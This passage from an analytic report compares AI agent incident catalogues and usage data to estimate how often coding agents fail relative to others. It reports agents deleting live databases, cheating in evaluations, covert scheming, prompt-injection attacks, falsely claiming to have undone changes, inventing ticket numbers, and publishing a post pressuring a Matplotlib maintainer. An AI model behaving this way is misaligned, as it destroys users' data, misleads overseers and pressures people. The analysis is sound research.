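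Wang and colleagues similarly warn that their incident totals for each company probably reflect the size and openness of its user base. Anthropic's products appear in 53 incidents, OpenAI's in 50 and Google's in 22. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI also include incidents from those companies' own evaluations.

METR also chose incidents for their interest. Its evaluations found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated, and it listed the 18 that seemed most interesting in a quick review. METR scores each incident for overreach and deception but does not sort incidents by kind of agent, so the list gives no figure for the share that involved coding agents.

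Its definition also excludes most of the failures that matter for a comparison with customer service, because it covers only agents that deliberately act against someone's intentions. It leaves out an agent that misreads the policy and tells a shopper the wrong returns deadline, and a coding agent that deletes a live database it mistook for a test copy.

METR observes that none of the agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is less reassuring about agents in general than about these 44 cases, because an agent that had erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

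### What the news picks up

The AI Incident Database is much broader, covering harms and near harms from every kind of AI, including driverless cars, facial recognition and deepfakes. Its entries were numbered up to 1828 by mid-November 2026, and only a small share of them involve agents.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 109 entries that the database added from February to April 2026. Scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media were the largest group, with 22, followed by political misinformation with 16. Only seven were failures of agents or workflow software. Going by their descriptions, five of those seven involved coding agents:

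- Claude Code removed DataTalks.Club's servers.
- Google's Antigravity wiped a user's entire drive while clearing a project's temporary files.
- Cursor's agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms.
- Press reports implicated Amazon's Kiro in a 13-hour outage of one of its cloud services, which Amazon blamed on misconfigured access controls.
- An agent published a post attacking a volunteer who looks after the charting software Matplotlib, after the project closed its proposed change.

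Incidents involving coding agents make up 5% of the batch but 71% of the agent failures in it. The first figure is low mainly because deepfake scams are so common.

Atherton's next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which covers the following three months, has 148 entries and combines agents and cybersecurity into one group of 11. None of the 11 is an accident with a coding agent, whereas the same two groups in the earlier batch had five such accidents among 12 entries. The drop does not mean that coding agents stopped causing accidents. Atherton explains that clusters partly reflect what was being researched for the database at the time, and that this batch contains a cluster of entries from Kosovo because he had gone looking for them. Some events from late July also missed the cut-off, and the batch includes a February incident in which an office agent deleted email.

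News coverage favours stories about people. Many of the scams in the database use the face of someone familiar, such as Elton John, Oprah Winfrey or a well-known local doctor, and Atherton notes that the prominence of deepfake scams in news reports makes them prominent in the database too. The failures of other agents in the database often have a similar appeal. One office agent deleted 15 years of family photos, and another went through the inbox of Meta's director of alignment. A support bot at Meta let attackers take over high-profile Instagram accounts. Journalists have little reason to report on a bot that misquotes a returns policy to an unknown shopper.

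Deleted databases don't especially interest the press either. In the AI Incident Database, the Replit deletion has five reports, the PocketOS deletion three and the DataTalks.Club deletion two, while a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code has 34. The number of reports also depends on what people submit, so it is only a rough sign of press interest. Still, it suggests that coding accidents are in the record more because developers write them up than because newspapers cover them.

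The OECD's monitor is the most automated of these collections. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor finds incidents in reputable international news outlets, using a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. By October 2026 the OECD listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could have led to harm. The OECD also noted that incidents had been getting more media attention but making up a smaller share of all AI news.

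An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, divides the monitor's contents into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, privacy and health. Such themes describe who was harmed and how, but give little information about the kind of system involved. Kumar and colleagues reviewed the general repositories and found that none consistently required the details needed to compare agents, such as which tools an agent had and whether it acted on its own. A story can be newsworthy without those details, so even a collection of 18,100 incidents can be of little use for estimating what share of agent failures involve coding agents.

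### A security company's count

Cyera, a data-security company, has tried to extract the agent failures from these larger collections. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) began with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, the OECD, the security press and online communities. They used an AI model to clean and group the reports, then reviewed the results manually and verified 344 incidents relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system did damage without any attacker.

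The article's main finding is that deletions of data or code are the largest category of real-world damage, making up 65 of 137 cases (47%). It describes these deletions as "overwhelmingly driven by AI coding agents" but gives no exact number for coding. Several of its examples come from Claude Code's issue tracker on GitHub, which is unlikely to contain failures of shopping or support agents.

The article's text counts 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, but its chart shows 69 and 10. Some of the classification is also loose. The service disruptions include stalled robotaxis, and one of the data exposures involves customer records from a Sears chatbot that were left publicly accessible because of a storage mistake, not an agent's action. The article also presents the Amazon outage as the result of an agent's decision without mentioning that Amazon disputes this. Cyera has a commercial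 interest in the subject, and the article recommends security controls to businesses.

The broad pattern still agrees with ROGUE-AI, where wrong targets and data loss are also the most common real harms. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump from December onwards, which they attribute to companies letting coding tools act unattended. That explanation is less certain than the pattern, because more users, or users more willing to report, would produce the same jump. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours public and dramatic incidents and almost certainly undercounts those that leave no trace.

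### How the search channel sets the mix

The catalogues disagree about coding mainly because they draw on different supplies of reports.

| Catalogue | Main supply | Largest group | Coding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Web searches by area of use | Planted instructions, 41% | 34%, or 55% without outside influence and evaluations |
| Kumar and colleagues | 17 channels, many in security | Disclosures and demonstrations, 59% | No count published |
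| METR | Its own tests and AI companies' documents | Anthropic's system cards, 48% | Not sorted by kind of agent |
| Atherton, February to April 2026 | News and submissions | Synthetic-media scams, 20% | 5%, or 71% of agent failures |
| Halamish and Tokarev | Other collections, press and online communities | Deletions, 47% of real-world damage | No total, but most deletions |

The effect is simple to write down. If a share $w_k$ of a catalogue's records comes from group $k$, and coding makes up a share $s_k$ of that group, then coding's share of the whole catalogue is

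$$c = \sum_k w_k s_k.$$

For ROGUE-AI, the groups are outside influence (52% of records, 30% of them coding), vendor evaluations (15%, none of them coding) and everything else (33%, 55% of them coding). The overall coding share is therefore $0.52 \times 0.30 + 0.15 \times 0 + 0.33 \times 0.55 \approx 0.34$.

Coding's share of recorded incidents depends on how many reports each source publishes, even if every agent behaves the same. If AI companies had published none of those 30 evaluation incidents, coding's share would have been 40%. If they had published twice as many, it would have been 29%. Users have also filed thousands of reports about coding agents on issue trackers, and adding 200 eligible ones to ROGUE-AI would raise coding's share to 67%.

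Agreement between catalogues is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them share sources. The PocketOS deletion is in the AI Incident Database and in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The Cyera article, which draws on both collections, opens with the same incident. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's records, so the tool adds labels but no new incidents.

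Combining collections doesn't solve this by itself. Popchanovska and colleagues merged 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, another repository built on news reports, without removing duplicate events. The duplicates did little harm to their study of how organisations respond to incidents, but in a count of failures by kind of agent, they would give extra weight to the best-known accidents.

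## How much agent use is coding

The catalogues record failures but not how much agents are used, so usage figures have to come from other sources, mostly companies that sell agents. In those companies' figures, coding makes up anywhere from less than a tenth of use to well over half, depending on the product and on whether they count actions, sessions or people. Coding agents are therefore under-represented in the public record by some of these measures and heavily over-represented by others.

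### Counting actions

The representation ratio of about 0.7 is based on a sample of tool calls that Anthropic published in February 2026. About half of the calls were for software engineering. Customer service, business intelligence, sales, finance and e-commerce each had a much smaller share. Anthropic warns that sampling single calls overstates the share of work made up of many small steps, and it can't correct for this because it has no reliable way to group calls into sessions. The sample also doesn't separate real work from tests.

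Industry-wide evidence suggests an even larger share for coding. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools that developers published for agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads, which gives ratios of 0.5 and 0.4. The download figures cover only some of the tools, and Stein could not see whether agents ever called the tools after they were downloaded.

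These figures probably lean towards developers for the same reason that failure reports do. Stein counted tools on GitHub and other public sites where programmers look for software. An office worker who wants an agent to read her calendar is more likely to switch on a connector that came with the product. An unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built their own into Claude and ChatGPT. The download figures don't include people who use the built-in versions.

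Coding's share has also changed quickly. OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025) covers traffic through a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. Programming rose from 11% of all tokens, the units of text that models read and write, in May 2025 to around 50% in November. Those figures include plain chat as well as agents. Coding's 34% of incidents is about three times its share of tokens in May but only two-thirds of its share in November, so comparing a catalogue that begins in January 2025 with a single month's usage can be misleading.

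### Counting sessions

A failure usually belongs to a whole job, so sessions are a more natural unit than tool calls. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt led to around ten actions on average. That gives a rough conversion of 40 actions per session.

If coding makes up a share $u$ of tool calls, and a session takes $a$ calls in coding and $b$ calls in other work, then coding's share of sessions is

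$$\frac{u/a}{u/a + (1-u)/b}.$$

If coding accounts for half of all calls ($u = 0.5$) and averages 40 calls per session ($a = 40$), while other agents average ten, then coding accounts for only 20% of sessions, and its representation ratio rises from 0.7 to 1.7. The ratio exceeds 1 if other agents average fewer than about 20 calls per session. That seems likely for a support bot that looks up an order and quotes a policy, but the average can't be calculated from Anthropic's sample because its calls aren't linked into sessions.

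The direct counts of sessions each cover a single product. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions with an office agent in May 2026. Business processes and operations made up the largest share, at 33.4%, followed by content creation and copywriting at 16.4%. Software development accounted for 8.7%, and running servers and other infrastructure for 7%. If all agent use looked like this, coding's ratio would be 3.9, or 2.1 with infrastructure included.

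Cowork sessions don't represent all agent use, because developers are more likely to write code in Claude Code. We also can't combine the data from the two products to get a total, because Anthropic sampled Cowork only up to a fixed number of sessions per hour, which shows the mix of work but not the volume. The 0.8% of sessions on customer support is weak evidence about customer-service agents, because it counts people using an office agent for support work, whereas most customer-service agents talk to customers directly.

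People also use coding agents for work other than coding. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic classified 56% of sessions as writing, fixing, testing or orchestrating code, 17% as operating software, 14% as planning or exploring, and 13% as analysis or prose. Writing prose and analyzing data grew from about 10% of sessions to about 20% over the seven months.

The incident counts and these usage figures don't match exactly, because Wang and colleagues labelled incidents by setting, whereas the usage figures describe the work. If Claude Code deletes someone's holiday photos while tidying a folder, a catalogue might record a coding incident, but a usage study would record office work. Such cases raise coding's representation ratio without any extra failures in coding work.

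Changes in classification can affect coding's measured share as much as changes in use. In a June report on the economics of Claude, Anthropic (2026) put code and technical work at about a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations, for a ratio of 2.0. Four months earlier, according to The Decoder, coding had made up 35% of use on the Claude website. Some coding was moving from the website to other products at the time, but the June report also sorted conversations by their main output, so a conversation about a bug might now count as an explanation. Many of these conversations were plain chats, so they are a poor denominator for agent use.

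Coding is a small part of what people do with browser agents. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) classified the requests of 100,000 people who used the agent in Comet, a browser made by Perplexity. The largest groups of requests were productivity (36%), learning (21%), media (16%) and shopping (10%). Programming was a separate category within productivity, but not one of the six categories that the paper lists as having more than 5% of requests.

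### Counting people

Measuring use by users instead of tokens can reverse the result, even for the same customers in the same month. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's Codex with ChatGPT in the four weeks to 11 June 2026. Among people with accounts through an organisation, 17.3% used Codex, but Codex produced 63.3% of the tokens. If all Codex use is coding and all ChatGPT use is something else, coding's representation ratio is 1.9 by users and 0.5 by tokens.

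The gap is wider for individual accounts. Fewer than 1% of individual users used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the group's tokens. So the average Codex user got at least 20 times as much text from Codex as the average individual user got from ChatGPT.

Johnston and colleagues' breakdown of Codex users by their most common kind of request puts developers at about 59% of individual users and 68% of organisational users. OpenAI's announcement, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), implies a higher share. It put knowledge workers at about 20% of users, and Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* put personal users at just over 5%, which leaves about 75% for developers. The announcement also said that the number of knowledge workers was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

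Johnston and colleagues found that ChatGPT used an external tool in 21.9% of turns, compared with 60.3% for Codex. If people took ten turns with ChatGPT for every one with Codex, ChatGPT would have more than three times as many turns with tools. Coding would then be a minority of agent use, if every turn with a tool counted. A stricter definition would exclude most of those turns, because a single web search hardly counts as agent use.

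Coding's share is smallest when measured by employment. Anthropic reports that computer and mathematical workers make up 4% of employment in the United States but about 30% of the Claude users who answered its survey. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) puts the software domain at 7.6% of total employment. These figures show how much more prominent coding is in the record than in employment. They provide little evidence about failure, since many of the other workers may not use agents.

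The natural way to measure the use of customer-service agents is to count the customers served, but no public data allow a direct comparison between that count and the number of developers who use coding agents. If ten people talked to a company's support agent for every developer who used a coding agent, coding would account for 9% of users, and its ratio would be 3.7.

The table divides coding's share of incidents by each measurement of its share of use. The last column leaves out incidents caused by outside influence and those from AI companies' own evaluations, which raises coding's share of incidents from 34% to 55%.

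| What is counted | Coding's share | Ratio, all incidents | Ratio, narrower selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of public agent tools | 90% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Published agent tools | 67% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Tokens, OpenAI's organisational users | 63.3% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Tool calls on Anthropic's API | About 50% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude survey respondents, by occupation | About 30% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's organisational users | 17.3% | 1.9 | 3.2 |
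| Claude chat and Cowork conversations | About 17% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Cowork sessions | 8.7% | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| US employment | 4% | 8.4 | 13.8 |

With all incidents included, the ratio is below 1 in every row that counts tools, calls or tokens and above 1 in every row that counts conversations, sessions or people. Coding agents dominate any count of activity because they work through long chains of small steps, so the 0.7 is weak evidence that coding is under-represented. The higher ratios are flawed too, because several of them come from products that developers don't mainly use for coding, or include people who only chat.

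The latest usage figures date from May and June 2026, while the ROGUE-AI catalogue runs to October. If use outside software kept growing faster than coding after June, coding's current share of use is lower than the table shows.

### Putting real counts into the formula

Usage shares also make it possible to try the formula for comparing failure rates on real counts. ROGUE-AI contains 67 coding incidents and five customer-facing ones. Coding's share of tool calls is about 50%. For customer service, 3% is an assumption that fits Anthropic's description of "a few percentage points". With $c$ for coding and $s$ for customer service,

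$$\frac{f_c}{f_s} = \frac{67}{5} \times \frac{3}{50} \times \frac{p_s}{p_c} \approx 0.8 \times \frac{p_s}{p_c}.$$

Coding agents would fail about 0.8 times as often per tool call as customer-service agents if both kinds of failure were equally likely to reach the catalogue, and about 0.08 times as often if coding failures were ten times as likely to reach it.

This is an illustration, because nobody has measured the reporting probabilities and the other inputs are uncertain too. If the assumed 3% were 1%, the 0.8 would become 0.27, and if it were 5%, 1.3. The count of five customer-facing incidents is also very small. If such incidents turn up at random, a count of five is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a long-run average anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7. Because of that uncertainty alone, the result could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.5.

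The incidents and the tool calls also cover different sets of agents. The incidents involve products from many companies over nearly two years, while the calls come from one company over a few months. Many of the incidents are also attacks staged by researchers, and the number of those attacks has little to do with how much people used the product.

Measuring failures per session can reverse the answer again. A coding session takes about 40 calls. If a customer-service session takes two, each coding session has 20 times as many chances to go wrong. If failures of both kinds were equally likely to become public, coding agents would fail about 16 times as often per session. If coding failures were ten times as likely to become public, coding agents would still fail 1.6 times as often. Coding would be safer per session only if its failures were more than 16 times as likely to become public.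 That is a large difference in reporting, though far smaller than the factor of 180 in the invented example with five stages of reporting.

### Who uses coding agents

The chance that a failure is reported depends partly on who is watching the agent. According to Anthropic, people who have used Claude Code for around ten sessions interrupt it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users do so in around 9%. New users let the agent work without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions of experience. Anthropic thinks experienced users watch for trouble instead of checking every step. They may also take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions whoever was watching.

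Users most often interrupted agents to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), while in 7% they had enough help to carry on alone. An interruption isn't a failure report, and some interruptions prevent failures, which then never enter the record. Still, a developer who stops an agent halfway has seen what it was doing.

Not everyone who uses a coding agent knows much about the task. In the study of Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating was based on how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. It applied to the task, not the person's job, so an accountant who had never used Python could rate as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts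 had to enforce.

A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Novices were at least partly successful in 77% of sessions, compared with 91–92% for the more expert groups. Easier tasks probably don't explain the gap, because Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, subject and estimated value from the same month. Part of the gap could still be circular, because Claude rated both expertise and outcome from the same transcript, and a person whose session goes badly may look less expert.

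Understanding the task mattered more for success than having a job in software. In sessions that changed code, people in software-related occupations had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Anthropic could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions, but the results suggest that people without a coding background can get working programs from these agents if they know what the program has to do.

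Novices differ most from other users in what happens after something goes wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's. These sessions leave no broken program or changed code to screenshot, and the user may not know whether the agent or the request was at fault. Novices probably report fewer of their failures, though nobody has measured this. If so, the public record undercounts their failures even within coding, and the average coding failure could become less likely to be reported as more non-developers take up coding agents.

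Technical people also use other kinds of agent. Yang and colleagues found that people working in digital technology made up 28% of those who adopted Comet's agent and sent 30% of its requests. Many browser-agent users could recognise and document a failure, yet only five of ROGUE-AI's 17 browser incidents happened without outside influence. A shortage of technical users is unlikely to fully explain the low count. More than half of requests to the Comet agent were for personal use, and a programmer has less reason to write up an agent that puts the wrong boots in her basket than one that breaks software she is paid to maintain.

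## Public transcripts, issue reports and recorded coding sessions

Posts on X and issue reports exist only because somebody chose to publish a failure. Some developers also let a tool save their whole sessions next to the code, including sessions in which nothing remarkable happened. These logs are therefore the least selective public record of how coding agents fail, and provide a rough check on what the posts and issue reports leave out.

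### Screenshots on X

*Scheming in the wild*, a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, covers posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the user or developer wants. It also counts behaviour that meets only half of this definition, such as openly ignoring an instruction, so an incident in its total may not involve concealment.

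The search collected 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model filtered out nearly 95% of them as irrelevant, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post together with its images. Of these, 895 reached the threshold of 5 out of 9. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents, or about one for every 4,900 posts collected.

The study accepts only screenshots and links to shared chats as evidence. The links are more reliable because they open the conversation on the AI company's own site, where the user can't doctor it. Screenshots are easier to fake, but they can show agents working outside a chat window.

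A score of 5 means that the post contains clear evidence and that an ordinary mistake is the less plausible explanation. Under the scoring instructions, the model had to choose the lower score when unsure. Even so, 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold by one point would have cut the total to 182. The scores look reasonably consistent. On 52 test posts, the model agreed with the human consensus slightly more closely (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than two expert reviewers agreed with each other (0.70).

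The number of incidents per month grew 4.9-fold, much faster than the discussion around them.

| Posts on X | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts kept after screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Separate incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

If incidents had grown only as fast as the number of posts that passed screening, the last month would have had about 110. The increase in posts therefore can't explain most of the rise. The study lists more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in what people report, and a greater tendency to misbehave as possible causes. Companies and open-source developers released several agent products during those five months, including the agent framework OpenClaw and new Codex models. Without usage figures, the study can't separate these explanations. Publicity may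 also have contributed, since the last month began two days before an agent published its attack on the Matplotlib volunteer.

The study does not measure how far X over-represents coding agents, but at least 12 of the 26 different incidents in its table of examples come from coding tools or code repositories. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate kinds of behaviour, so the share among all 698 incidents could be quite different.

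Another example is close to a customer-service failure. Over several months Grok, the chatbot built into X, told a user that edits suggested for the online encyclopedia Grokipedia were in an internal review queue, and gave ticket numbers and waiting times of 48 to 72 hours. Grok had no access to any such queue, and admitted this when the user confronted it. Someone who had asked only once would probably have accepted the answer.

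*Scheming in the wild* found that most of the harm was minor or easy to undo, and attributes this to agents working mainly with code and data, where people have backups and version control. The pattern may also reflect who posts on X. A collection with more shopping or payment agents might contain more irreversible losses.

### The Matplotlib case

Only one incident reached a score of 8, and it did not involve a complaint from the agent's own user. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request to Matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month. A pull request is a proposed code change that a maintainer can accept or close. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), this one offered a small speed improvement in response to an issue labeled "Good first issue".

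Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the request. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains that the issue was open only to human contributors, at a time when the volunteers were struggling with a flood of AI-generated code. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh by name of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The post complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

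*Scheming in the wild* gave the case its high score because the agent took several steps towards getting its code accepted and tried to pressure a person who controlled important software. The agent's owner later published its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for this behavior.

According to an account on the Longterm Wiki, the owner came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw and switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The owner did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post.

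Some doubt remains about how independently the agent acted, since much of the evidence comes from its anonymous owner, who has an interest in the answer. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls it an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people had posed as AI on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Ars Technica also attributed AI-fabricated quotations to Shambaugh in its coverage, then withdrew the article. Shambaugh complained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that false information about him had already entered the permanent public record.

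Despite these problems, few agent failures are as easy for outsiders to examine as this one. The proposed change, its rejection, the agent's reply and the blog post were all public from the start, because open-source developers work in public. Shambaugh also had his own blog and knew how to explain what had happened.

### Faults filed on GitHub

Complaints on issue trackers are less dramatic than those on X. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched issue trackers for failures that did harm during ordinary use, with no attacker involved. They started with 16,586 issues from 13 repositories for coding tools and models. They used a vote among three language models to narrow these to 789 relevant issues, and human reviewers confirmed 547.

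The most common type of failure, with 221 cases, was an agent ignoring an instruction or constraint. Destructive operations such as deleting files accounted for 134 cases, and 86 involved what the study calls deception, where the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. An issue can count under more than one type. More than 65% of the cases arose when agents were fixing bugs or setting up or configuring software.

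In one of them, a developer told Claude Code to add new code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It then claimed that it had undone the change and had a file comparison showing no differences. The developer could look at the files and see that this was false.

Some coding failures still stay hidden for a long time. Another developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset, and the agent chose a business-grade database at $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data. Everything worked, so the developer noticed the mistake only six months later, from a bill of about $2,400 for a service that should have cost roughly $30.

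Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures, or about 60%, as high or critical. That share reflects how the cases were selected more than how severe coding agents' failures usually are. Issue trackers over-represent failures that are severe and easy to see, as Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge, and the reviewers had also removed bugs that had no effect on operations. Most of the cases come from a few tools, such as Claude Code, and Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this to the tools' popularity and busy issue trackers.

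The collection is more useful for finding problems that researchers had overlooked. Alongside the issues, the study reviewed 185 research papers on the safety of AI-generated code. Destructive operations and unauthorised access, two of the three most frequent types in the issues, appeared in none of the papers, and ignored instructions appeared in two. This gap was worth filling regardless of how often agents delete files. But all 13 repositories belong to coding tools or models, so this search could not have revealed a similar gap for customer-service agents.

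### When developers notice

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) examines far fewer issues in much more detail. A script ranked 1,161 issues about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI by how informative they seemed. Yan, working alone, assessed 106 issues, including 16 from an earlier search, and reconstructed 30 episodes in which an agent or its controls did not behave as the user expected.

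In 16 of the 30 reports, the person noticed the problem only after damage had occurred. In nine, they noticed while the agent was acting, and in five, after it had acted but before the action had further effects. No report described anyone spotting the problem before the agent acted. Most of these people were experienced developers who had version control, logs and often the agent's source code to help them.

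One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders, a documented feature, but the rules did not cover the way the agent was editing files. The agent corrupted a text file by inserting an invisible character. The user noticed days later, when the version control software stopped treating the file as text. By then the damaged copy had reached the shared repository and the backups, so restoring the file brought back the corruption. The rule system had worked as designed, but the user had no way to see what it covered. Yan found 17 episodes of this kind and only three in which a control that the user had understood correctly failed to work.

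The 16 late discoveries can't be used to estimate how often coding agents fail, or what share of their failures are discovered late. Yan picked well-documented episodes with real consequences, and developers who stop an agent in time have less to write about, so the study probably underrepresents failures caught early. It also contains no failures that went entirely unnoticed, because every episode begins with somebody's report. The study does show that technical skill doesn't guarantee early detection, and Yan suspects that detecting failures early would be even harder for users of less transparent agents.

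GitHub reports are unusually good evidence because outsiders can install the same coding agent and run it again. Nobody outside a bank can rerun its support agent on a past conversation with the same settings and customer records. In 14 of the 30 episodes, the problem was reproduced by another person or in a controlled comparison. Yan confirmed the cause in the source code or a code change in three more, and a maintainer confirmed it in one. In the other 12, the explanation of what went wrong rests only on the reporter's account.

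AI is also starting to make failures easier to report. An AI system helped draft two of the reports behind the episodes, according to disclosures in those reports, and an agent wrote a third. A coding agent already has the commands and error messages, so asking it to write up the fault takes little effort. If this becomes common, the number of reports of coding agent failures could rise even if agents don't fail more often.

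Yan stopped after three batches of 30 issues because reconstruction took so long, leaving 510 promising issues unread. The last batch produced five new kinds of technical fault, one more than each of the first two, so there are many more to find. The public record of coding failures is therefore larger than researchers have managed to read, while reports are scarce for most other agents.

### Sessions recorded from start to finish

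Some developers use SpecStory, a tool that saves their conversations with a coding agent as text files inside the project. If they publish the project on GitHub with those files included, anyone can read the conversations. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 14,789 sessions in such files, dating from September 2024 to April 2026.

They added 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. The SWE-chat sessions come from developers who install a free tool from a company called Entire, which saves each session to a separate branch of the project and links it to the resulting code changes. The tool also records which lines the agent wrote and which the human wrote. Baumann and colleagues' software regularly searches GitHub for public projects with such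 a branch, downloads the sessions and removes names, passwords and other private details.

SWE-chat had about 6,000 sessions when it was first released in April 2026. By September it had almost 18,000 from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The users are still a narrow group of early adopters who work on public projects and agreed to have their sessions logged, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own code.

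Tang and colleagues count a failure when the developer visibly objects, for example by correcting the agent or repeating an instruction. A language model picked out 29,896 possible cases from the full sessions, and a second pass rejected those the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. The agent did the wrong thing or claimed too much, and the developer had to redirect it. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. In 11 episodes, or 0.07%, the damage was hard to reverse. These severity labels are among the study's weaker ones, since the model matched the experts' label in only 64% of a test sample. Even at that error rate, serious damage would be common only if the model's errors leaned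 heavily toward understating it.

This is a very different picture from the one in the issue trackers, where 60% of confirmed failures were high or critical. The two studies do not use the same severity scale. As a rough exercise, though, suppose that the 326 serious issues correspond to the 1,372 recorded episodes that damaged a system, and that the remaining 221 issues correspond to the other 14,746 episodes. If both studies drew on the same underlying failures, the damaging ones would be more likely to end up among the confirmed issues by a factor of

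$$\frac{326/221}{1{,}372/14{,}746} \approx 16.$$

Part of this factor comes from the reviewers, who discarded bugs without operational effects, and part from differences between the two groups of users. But a much smaller factor would still distort the record. If damaging failures were only five times as likely as other failures to enter the record, they would make up about a third of the reports even though they are 9% of the failures.

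In contrast to the rise on X, Tang and colleagues found that episodes per user message in the recorded sessions fell between February 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes all five months of the X study. The two findings are compatible. Many more people could be using agents that fail less often, and the kinds of failure covered by the X study could be becoming more common even as failures overall become less common. Ignored instructions and inaccurate claims about finished work did make up a growing share of the episodes. Some of the overall fall may come from a change in the sample, because later months contain more sessions with command-line agents, which had fewer episodes per message throughout.

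### What a definition based on objection misses

Only 1,504 of the study's 16,118 episodes (9.3%) had a visible resolution. In the rest, the conversation moved on or stopped, and the transcript doesn't show whether the agent had solved the problem. Among the episodes with a visible resolution, 91.5% needed the developer to correct the agent before it fixed the problem. Agents corrected themselves in 3%, and developers took over the work in 5.5%.

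The definition of an episode also pushes the 91.5% upwards. An episode is counted only if the developer objected, so a mistake that an agent notices and fixes straight away is usually left out. The figure is therefore poor evidence that agents seldom correct themselves, though it is evidence that developers do a lot of correcting.

Developers can also reject an agent's work without saying so. They may fix a small mistake in the editor because that is faster than explaining it, and the transcript then looks like a success. Tang and colleagues note that this affects some failures more than others, because people tend to object when an agent ignores an instruction or does more than they asked, but often repair minor coding errors by hand. The gap between ignored instructions (38% of episodes) and faulty code (18%) may therefore be smaller than it appears.

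SWE-chat can detect some of this silent rejection because it compares what the agent wrote with what the developer kept. According to Baumann and colleagues, 59% of the code that agents produced survived into the saved version, and users deleted about 30% of it. In 92 of 100 deletions checked, the code did not reappear in any form, so developers had mostly discarded it rather than moved it. A deletion doesn't always mean the agent failed, since people also change their minds, but a study of conversations alone would have missed most of these deletions.

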